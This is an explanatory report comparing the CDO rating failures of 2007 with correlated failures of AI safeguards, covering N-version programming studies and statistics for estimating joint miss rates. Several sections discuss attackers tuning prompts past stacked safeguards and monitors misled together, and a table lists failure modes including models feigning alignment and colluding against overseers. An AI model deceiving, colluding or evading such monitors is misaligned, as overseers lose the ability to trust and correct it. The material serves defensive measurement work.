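Investors had a costly warning in May 2005. Hedge funds, attracted by a large upfront fee, had sold what amounted to protection on the riskiest tranche of corporate debt indices. They had hedged with offsetting positions in the mezzanine tranche, using the Gaussian model to calculate the size of the offset. On May 5, rating agencies unexpectedly downgraded Ford and General Motors. The mezzanine tranches moved in the opposite direction from what the funds expected, so the hedge added to their losses. That year, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page article on the model's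 limitations.

### Predicted and realised losses

In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA, according to figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Of 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year, 27 fell from AAA to below investment grade ("junk").

The downgrades were also unusually deep. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that the average downgrade of a structured security was 4.7 notches, or rating steps, in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. For ordinary corporate bonds, the average had been only 1.8 notches even during the wave of bankruptcies in 2001–2002. The agencies had long experience of rating companies one at a time, and those ratings held up much better.

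A downgrade is only a change of opinion, so comparing the original ratings with actual losses is a fairer test. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report, gives both. Moody's benchmark for its top rating, Aaa, was an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. Among securities issued in 2006, just under 10% of the Aaa mortgage securities failed to make promised payments of principal, as did over 80% of the Aaa bonds from CDOs built from such securities.

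Unlike a failure rate, an expected loss also depends on how much investors lose when a bond fails, but that difference can't explain a gap this large. Even if each failed Aaa CDO bond had lost only 1% of its value, the average loss would have been at least 0.8%, or 500 times the benchmark. Fitch's default rate of 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds is a closer comparison, although it comes from another agency and covers ten years. The 80% failure rate is more than 400 times as high.

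One defence is that the agencies were unlucky. A single crash is one draw of the common factor, however many bonds fail in it, so it can't show how often such crashes happen. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, doubt that bad luck alone explains the crisis. They cite Longstaff and Rajan, who found that prices of a corporate debt index between 2003 and 2005 implied a 35% loss about once in 763 years. Blaming only bad luck might mean believing that an event this rare had just happened.

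### Was the formula to blame?

In February 2009, *Wired* magazine called Li's model "the formula that killed Wall Street". The *Financial Times* followed with a similar article asking why no one had noticed the flaw. Donnelly and Embrechts reply that many people had noticed it. A 1998 report by Embrechts and two colleagues had described the dangers of relying on linear correlation. Embrechts presented this work in New York in March 1999 and explicitly mentioned that the Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence. Li came up to him in the coffee break to talk about copulas. Other researchers published alternative models in the following years, well before the crisis.

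This clears the mathematicians but makes the agencies look worse, because they adopted the model after its main weakness was public. Donnelly and Embrechts accept that the model was too simple for its purpose. They argue that many firms would have avoided AAA tranches if they had also tested them with a t, Clayton or Gumbel copula. They object to treating one formula as the cause of the crisis, because incentives caused much of the damage.

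The main incentive problem was moral hazard, where people take risks and others bear the losses. A bank that sells its loans has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. Banks were supposed to keep the riskiest part of each pool, but they did not always do so, and lending standards fell. Lending to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit records, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the quality of the loans declined. The rating agencies also had a conflict of interest, since they advised banks on structuring securities and then rated the same securities for a fee.

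The agencies also made assumptions about house prices that no choice of copula could have corrected. In a call with the investment firm First Pacific Advisors in March 2007, Fitch said its model assumed that prices would keep rising. It said the model would start to break down if prices were flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for a long time. Moody's newer mortgage model ran 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff. Actual prices had fallen 31% nationally by early 2009.

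Coval and colleagues' simulation supports Donnelly and Embrechts on this point. It uses a simplified version of the industry's standard model throughout, and changing the correlation or the default probability is enough to lower the ratings. An agency could therefore have made a serious mistake even with the right copula if its inputs were wrong. The simulation can't show how much of the actual loss came from the inputs and how much from the copula, because both were wrong in 2007.

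There is also direct evidence that agency staff departed from the model. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs that one of the three main agencies had rated between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that received the rating. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The gap was largest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where an average of 42.6% qualified under the model and the agency granted 69.4%.

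Griffin and Tang found that legitimate reasons for these adjustments, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain them, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. They estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and published default standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. The agency's final ratings were even more optimistic than the Gaussian model, which was already too optimistic about joint defaults.

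Even the correlation that went into the model depended on who chose it. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two teams within one agency that used the same model. The ratings team dealt with the banks and issued the original rating, and the surveillance team monitored the CDO afterwards. For 355 CDOs that both teams assessed within 180 days, the surveillance team's figures implied a correlation about 15% higher on average than the ratings team's. The gap predicted which AAA tranches the agency would later downgrade. On the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for that rating but had not been downgraded.

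A pool is often incomplete when the agency first rates it, so later changes in the loans could explain some of this gap. That explanation is less likely because Griffin and Tang found a similar gap among pools that were complete or nearly so. The results are consistent with commercial pressure on the ratings team, though they don't show what any individual analyst intended.

Other researchers put more weight on the models or on how the agencies organised their work. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers shopped around for the best rating. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping can't explain most of the failures. They see overreliance on statistical models as one of the main causes, because the models did not account for economy-wide defaults.

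*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews, mostly with people who worked in these markets. At each rating agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When banks began to build CDOs from mortgage securities, the CDO group took the existing ratings of those securities as inputs and analysed the result much like any other CDO. The mortgage group had traditionally worried more about borrowers repaying early than about defaults, and had no explicit concept of correlation. Neither group was responsible for asking how a fall in house prices would affect both the mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them. The International Monetary Fund later estimated losses of $290 billion on these CDOs, the largest category in its total of $1.4 trillion.

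The evidence fits Donnelly and Embrechts's account better than the popular one. The formula made it easy to produce a very low estimate of the chance of joint failure, but people chose its inputs, adjusted its results upwards and had reasons to welcome a low estimate.

### What carries over to safeguards

The arithmetic of the two-bond example applies unchanged to safeguards. The results of the 100-bond simulation transfer less directly, because its senior tranche begins to lose money when about a quarter of the bonds have defaulted, whereas a stack of safeguards fails only when every layer misses. In both cases, though, an estimate of a very rare joint failure magnifies errors in its inputs. If a developer's estimates of the miss rates of three independent layers are half the true rates, the true joint miss rate is eight times the estimate.

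Coval and colleagues suggest averaging over the possible values of uncertain inputs instead of using a single best guess. Suppose an analyst thinks a group of independent bonds all have the same default probability, which is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Using the average of 10% gives a 1% chance that two bonds both default. But the chance is 0.25% in the first case and 2.25% in the second, which averages to 1.25%. For three bonds, it is 0.175% instead of 0.1%. The same averaging works for safeguards' miss rates, and it matters more as a developer adds layers.

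The organisational problems could also recur. If one team measures a guard model's miss rate and another uses that rate to assess the whole stack, no one may be responsible for measuring how the layers fail together. A team that needs a low joint miss rate before it can release a model is in much the same position as the agency's ratings team. The comparison of the agency's two teams is a reason to have someone outside the release team choose the correlation.

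The biggest difference between loans and AI safeguards is that safeguards face attackers. Someone attacking a stack of safeguards can keep changing a prompt until it gets past every layer, so a correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too low for the attacks that follow. A homeowner who stops paying the mortgage is not trying to bring down a pool of loans, and learns nothing from other homeowners' defaults about how to do so. The nearest equivalent in finance was the banks that arranged CDOs, which could change a deal until it passed. Griffin and Tang note that these banks had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the likely result before asking for a rating.

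Safeguards also have no market price. Traders could buy and sell insurance against defaults on mortgage securities, and an index of its price gave an early warning. By February 27, 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, the index for recently issued BBB securities had fallen from 100 to about 67. Moody's did not downgrade large numbers of comparable securities until October, almost eight months later. No such index exists for the chance that a guard model and a probe will miss the same attack, so no one can use a price to infer how correlated outsiders believe these failures are.

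Developers have one advantage over the rating agencies because they can cause the failures they want to study. House prices had not fallen across the United States since the Great Depression, so the agencies had little recent data on how mortgages default when prices fall nationwide. A developer can send thousands of attacks to every layer in a stack of safeguards and count the attacks that every layer misses.

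## Why do safeguards built separately fail on the same inputs?

Safeguards can fail together without a common event like the nationwide fall in US house prices that made mortgages default together. They can do so even if their developers share no code or data and never speak to each other, as long as some attacks are harder to detect than others. Software researchers worked this out in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions at once.

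### Difficulty alone is enough

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that different teams might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. For safeguards, θ(x) is the share of all safeguards developers might build that would miss attack x.

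Suppose two teams work without any contact, so that their programs are separate draws. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and the failure of one tells us nothing about the other. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will arrive next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

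**P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).**

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. Since a variance is never negative, this product never overestimates the joint failure rate of an average pair. It is exact only if every input is equally difficult.

Take a set of attacks in which 90% are easy, with a difficulty of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 55%. The average miss rate and the joint miss rate are

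E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325.

Each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, and 3.25% get past both, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation φ between their misses is 0.25, although the safeguards have nothing in common except the attacks they face. When the first safeguard misses an attack, the chance that the attack is hard rises from 10% to 55%, so the second safeguard's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 32.5%.

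Developers can therefore make each safeguard much better while barely reducing the joint miss rate. Suppose they fix every miss on the easy attacks and make no progress on the hard ones. Each safeguard's miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 3.25% to 3.03%, because the hard attacks already accounted for 93% of the joint misses. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a joint rate of 0.3%, a 70% drop from the same calculation before the fixes. The correlation between the safeguards' misses doubles, to 0.52.

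*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a more extreme example. On 99% of inputs, no program fails, and on the rest, the probability that a program fails ranges from 10% to 70%. On average, a program fails on 0.58% of all inputs and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. A very low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently, because the dependence comes from how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

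Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this affects a system that takes a majority vote among its versions. With an average failure rate of 0.02% and a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, the system needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion. It would need only five if the versions failed independently. If more than half of all possible versions fail on some input, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win on that input, whereas adding a layer to a stack of safeguards can never increase the joint miss rate.

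The formula describes an average over all the pairs that developers might have built. A particular pair can do better, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. The formula is also hard to use for predicting the joint miss rate of a new stack, because estimating θ(x) would take many separately built safeguards. Its main use is to show that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying the safeguards' miss rates.

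### Different methods, different blind spots

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Inputs then have one difficulty for programs built by method A, θ_A(x), and another for programs built by method B, θ_B(x). On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

**P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).**

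If the methods are the same, the covariance is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If they differ, it can be zero or even negative, when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. To see how much this could help, keep the figures from the worked example, so that each method finds 10% of attacks hard, and change only which attacks those are:

| Attacks that are hard for both methods | Joint miss rate |
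|---|---:|
| The same 10% | 3.25% |
| 1% of all attacks, the overlap expected by chance | 1% |
| None | 0.75% |

Removing the excess overlap provides most of the benefit. Using methods whose hard attacks never coincide adds only a little more.

The gain from using different methods depends on whether they tend to lead to failures on different inputs, not just on whether they work differently. Airbus required different methods for different versions of the flight control software on its A320. But separation also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

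### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), directly tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from every program.

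Knight and Leveson ran 27 student programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on a million random cases. They checked 241 results per case against those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, including two in which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

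Some pairs were far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Their φ is 0.59, the maximum that such unequal failure rates allow, so a stack of the two would have failed as often as the Virginia program alone.

Many of the mistakes were subtle, and programmers working separately made them for the same reason. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem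 they had found hardest.

Yet programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one program fail together in only eight cases. Knight and Leveson also later reported that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Comparing how two safeguards work is therefore a poor substitute for running them on the same inputs.

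Redundancy still helped. The average program failed in 0.07% of cases, while the average system of three programs taking a majority vote failed in about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program figure would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues note, however, that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

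The result drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs, which had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

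Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently. Their own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Their strongest answer was a replication by a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to blame the result on careless students, though the programs in all these studies were small and students wrote most of them.

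Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied, so their factor of ten should not be applied to safeguards. Their lesson that independence needs evidence still applies, but that evidence may be impossible to get where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

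### What AI safeguards have in common

People are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification because language models have lowered the cost of writing programs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, the versions are not the separate draws that Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

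Many AI safeguards also share origins. Two guard models may be fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) from the same base model, trained on much the same web text or on the output of the same larger model, or built by the same provider. Each of these is a common cause, a condition that can make several safeguards fail at once. Reliability engineers have a standard formula for common causes.

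Common causes add to the effect of difficulty. Suppose every guard model built on one base model misses a certain attack, and every guard model built on another catches it. If two developers each choose between the bases by tossing a coin, both safeguards miss the attack 25% of the time. If one coin toss decides for both developers, both miss it 50% of the time. Each safeguard's own chance of missing the attack is 50% either way, so its difficulty has not changed. The joint miss rate needs a third term:

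**P(both miss) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[c(X)].**

Here c(x) is the covariance between the two safeguards' misses on a given attack x. It is zero when the safeguards are separate draws and 0.25 in the coin example.

Using a different provider or base model may reduce the third term, but it won't help with attacks that are hard for every available method. These two sources of dependence are difficult to separate in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the dependence between most of their safeguards to difficulty on one model and about half that share on another. Yang's estimates for model judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss.

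The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary questions rather than attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both differed, so buying safeguards from two companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

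The 60% leaves out the cases in which only one model was wrong, so it is not a conditional miss rate. Those are the cases in which a second safeguard helps. A safeguard that can only block or allow has just one way to miss an attack, so two such safeguards that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. Difficulty may also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, since the questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially plausible wrong answer.

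### An audit of model judges

Model judges are language models that grade other models' answers or assess whether an agent's action is safe. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that might serve as judges share more failures than question difficulty can explain. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology.

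For each pair of models, the study measured a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. It then estimated how each model's error rate rose with difficulty and multiplied the pair's two rates question by question to get the number of joint errors expected if the models were independent once difficulty was known. The first index adds up the excess over that number, giving more weight to easy questions, where a joint error is more surprising. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, after allowing for how popular that answer was with the other models.

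Many pairs of models shared wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. The excess was strong within families such as Meta's Llama models, but it also appeared between models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge the others' answers to different questions, in law and business. Judges tended to be less reliable when they approved answers from models whose errors resembled their own. The rank correlation between the first index and this loss of precision was 0.51, and 0.44 on a set of mathematics problems. Without the extra weight for easy questions, the correlation on mathematics falls to 0.03.

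Correcting for the three judges' shared errors barely improved their combined accuracy. A majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also correcting for shared errors raised it to 88.2%.

The audit can't identify the cause of the association it finds, as Kuai and colleagues acknowledge. Its measure of difficulty also comes from other language models, so if all 18 models learned the same mistake from the same web text, the question would look hard and the audit would miss the common cause. On the other hand, a single difficulty score describes a question only crudely, and whatever it fails to capture may show up as dependence between models.

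Safeguards can also base their decisions on the same information. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors reading the same evidence can be misled together.

### Seven alignment techniques

Shared causes may also affect the innermost safeguard, the model's own trained behaviour. Dung and Mai assess seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make the model itself safe, against seven failure modes, which are conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

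Two of the failure modes concern how AI develops. A technique may reduce performance so much that developers won't use it (cost), or capabilities may advance too far or too suddenly for it to keep up (capability). A model may pretend to be aligned from early in training (deception), and several models may work together against the people overseeing them (collusion). Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). Some techniques stop working if checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it (checking). A model may also behave well in training but not in new situations (generalisation).

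| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
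| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the activations linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
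| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train a stronger model on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques require few resources and fit the way developers already train models, but they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the generalisation problem, a problem that affects every technique except Scientist AI.

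They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. For example, in the invented test of a guard model and a probe, the joint miss rate was 3.7%. Replacing the probe with an independent layer that misses 20% of attacks, twice as many as the probe, would cut the joint rate to 2%.

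This argument rests on theory rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also deliberately chose general failure modes, which are the most likely to affect many techniques, so the table can't show what proportion of all failures the techniques share. The table also gives no probabilities, and two techniques that share five rare failure modes might fail together less often than two that share a single frequent one.

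## How is the joint miss rate of two safeguards estimated from tests?

Safeguards fail together because some attacks are hard for any of them to catch and because they share origins. To measure how often a particular pair fails together, a developer has to run the same attacks against both and count the ones that both miss. Most mistakes come from counting the wrong thing or from having too few joint misses.

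### Three questions that tests confuse

A developer can test two safeguards, A and B, in three ways. The first is to attack each one separately, with prompts tuned to beat it, and check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both. The second is to send the same prompts to both and count how many both miss. The third is to attack the assembled stack and see what gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the result of one of these tests does not bound the results of the others.

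Two hypothetical cases show why. Each involves ten harmful requests. For each request, one prompt is tuned against the first safeguard and another is tuned separately against the second, which gives 20 prompts.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests that succeed against both A and B in separate attacks | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Prompts that both A and B miss | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Requests that succeed against the assembled stack | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

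In case 1, both searches succeed on every request, but each safeguard catches every prompt tuned against the other. An attacker who targets both at once still finds working prompts for six requests. In case 2, the search against A succeeds only on requests 1 to 5, and the search against B only on requests 6 to 10. All ten successful prompts beat both safeguards. But in the deployed stack, A rewrites each prompt before B reads it, so only two requests get through.

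Estimating φ in the joint miss formula requires testing both safeguards on the same prompts. If each safeguard is attacked separately, the result must also be compared with a baseline from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, because those runs tend to succeed on the same easy requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this baseline, and none of their pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded it.

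### Sending every prompt to every safeguard

In a shared-prompt test, the developer runs every safeguard on every attack, even after one of them has blocked it. A deployed stack usually stops at the first block to save computing time, so its logs contain no results from later layers for that attack. Each safeguard should also receive the original prompt, not a version that another layer has altered.

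The developer should record scores as well as verdicts, since verdicts don't show what would happen at other thresholds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* similarly notes that a measure that uses models' output probabilities may be preferable for comparing them where these are available.

Testers should also run the same prompts on the model with no safeguards. Some attacks fail because the model refuses or gives a useless answer, so letting such a prompt through a filter does no harm. Without this comparison, two filters that block nothing look perfectly correlated. Both let through exactly the attacks that work on the bare model, so their φ is 1, although the filters may have nothing else in common.

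When the joint miss rate is small, errors in judging the responses can also outnumber the real joint misses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader the same prompt twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time, so two safeguards that returned the same response could appear to differ. To prevent this, they gave identical responses a single label, decided by a majority of five votes. If the joint miss rate is around 0.1%, it makes sense for people to check every apparent joint miss and a sample of the apparent catches.

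### Five descriptions of one table

Yang gave language models acting as judges 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The published figures for two of these judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, imply the following counts, if an action that a judge refers to a human counts as caught:

| | Sonnet misses | Sonnet catches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **GPT-5.5 misses** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **GPT-5.5 catches** | 90 | 462 | 552 |
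| **Total** | 95 | 465 | 560 |

GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the actions and Sonnet misses 17%. Both miss 0.9%. The correlation between their misses is

φ = (5 × 462 − 3 × 90) / √(8 × 552 × 95 × 465) = 0.15.

This looks close to independence, yet Sonnet misses five of the eight actions that GPT-5.5 misses. With miss rates this unequal, φ could not exceed

φ_max = √(8 × 465 / (95 × 552)) = 0.27.

A more direct measure is the ratio of observed to predicted joint misses. If the safeguards missed independently, we would expect 8 × 95/560, or 1.4, joint misses, so the observed five are 3.7 times the prediction. This ratio also has a ceiling, 5.9, because there can be at most eight joint misses.

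The odds ratio compares Sonnet's odds of missing an action in two situations. When GPT-5.5 misses the action, the odds are 5 to 3. When GPT-5.5 catches it, they are 90 to 462. Dividing one by the other gives

(5/3) / (90/462) = 8.6.

An odds ratio of 1 means the two safeguards' misses are independent, and the ratio has no upper limit even when their miss rates differ. It is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Sonnet misses 62.5% of the actions that GPT-5.5 misses and 16.3% of those that GPT-5.5 catches. The odds ratio is 8.6, but the first rate is only about 3.8 times the second.

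The tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between scores assumed to follow a bell curve, is about 0.49. Using φ instead would predict about two joint misses rather than five.

| Measure | If independent | This pair | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet's conditional miss rate | 17% | 62.5% | 100% |
| φ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Observed over predicted joint misses | 1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
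| Odds ratio | 1 | 8.6 | No limit |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |

All five numbers come from the same four counts. A developer who publishes the counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### How many attacks a test needs

Five joint misses is a small count, and another 560 actions could easily have produced two or ten. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates compatible with a count. If a test finds k joint misses, the lower limit is the true rate that would produce k or more in 2.5% of tests of that size, and the upper limit is the true rate that would produce k or fewer in 2.5% of them. The interval is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, so it remains valid for small counts, unlike the usual "plus or minus two standard errors".

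The 95% interval for the joint miss rate, 5 out of 560, runs from 0.29% to 2.1%. The product of the two miss rates, 0.24%, lies just below it. The interval for Sonnet's conditional miss rate, 5 out of 8, runs from 24% to 91%. The odds ratio is no more precise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36. The standard error of its logarithm is roughly √(1/5 + 1/3 + 1/90 + 1/462), which depends almost entirely on the smallest cells.

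Two results from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* show the effect of sample size. In one set of 480 questions, all 15 language models got the same 16 wrong, a rate of 3.3% with an interval of 1.9% to 5.4%. In another set of 200, they all got the same 6 wrong, a rate of 3.0%, but the interval is wider, from 1.1% to 6.4%. As a rule of thumb, the relative error of a small rate is 1/√k, where k is the number of joint misses, so an estimate within about 10% takes 100 joint misses. At a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 joint misses would require a million attacks.

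A test with no joint misses still gives an upper limit. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 attacks without a single joint miss. If one turns up, the number rises to about 47,000. (These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for zero misses is about 3.7/n.)

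The rule assumes that the attacks are independent draws from one population, but a set of 300 variations on each of 100 requests doesn't meet that assumption. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per request and r is the correlation between their results. If r is only 0.1, the 30,000 attacks provide about as much information as 970 independent attacks, and the upper limit rises from 0.01% to 0.3%.

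As misses become rarer, measures of correlation become unreliable even sooner than the joint miss rate. φ is undefined if either safeguard misses nothing and very unstable if either misses only a few attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three runs against the same guard model on a strongly aligned target and found correlations between runs of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70.

### Testing only what gets past the first safeguard

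An attack that the first safeguard catches cannot be a joint miss, so there is no need to run the second safeguard on it just to estimate the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

If the first safeguard misses 1% of 30,000 attacks, the second has to process only 300. This saves a lot when the second safeguard is an expensive model or a human reviewer. But the developer still needs all 30,000 attacks to find those 300. The shortened test also doesn't measure the second safeguard's miss rate across all attacks, so it can't show whether the two safeguards are independent. And if the developer later relaxes the first safeguard's threshold to reduce false refusals, the second won't have been tested on the additional attacks the first lets through.

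Searching for prompts that beat the first safeguard would avoid the need for the 30,000 attacks as well, but it would change the population of prompts being tested. Prompts found by a search may be easier or harder for the second safeguard to catch than prompts from the original population that get past the first. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model fail. This method finds severe failures but doesn't show how likely they are.

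Suppose Yang had collected ten times as many of the actions that GPT-5.5 misses, and Sonnet had missed the same share of them. The top row of the table would read 50 and 30. The apparent joint miss rate would rise from 0.9% to 7.9%, and φ from 0.15 to 0.37. The odds ratio would still be 8.6, because multiplying a row by ten doesn't change it. To recover the original joint miss rate, the developer would count each action in the top row as one tenth of an action.

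Importance sampling extends this correction to any deliberate change in how often a test uses each input. If an input x has probability p(x) in the population and q(x) in the test, each joint miss counts as p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average over k tests:

P(both miss) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a joint miss and 0 otherwise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that moves testing step by step toward inputs on which a model tends to fail, and then reweights the results. For models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, the relative standard error was about 1%.

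In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

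Both studies concern a single model. The same weights would work for joint misses if the developer knew p(x), but nobody knows p(x) for attacks. Also, if q gives some kind of joint miss almost no probability, the test will probably not find it, and the estimate will look precise but be too low.

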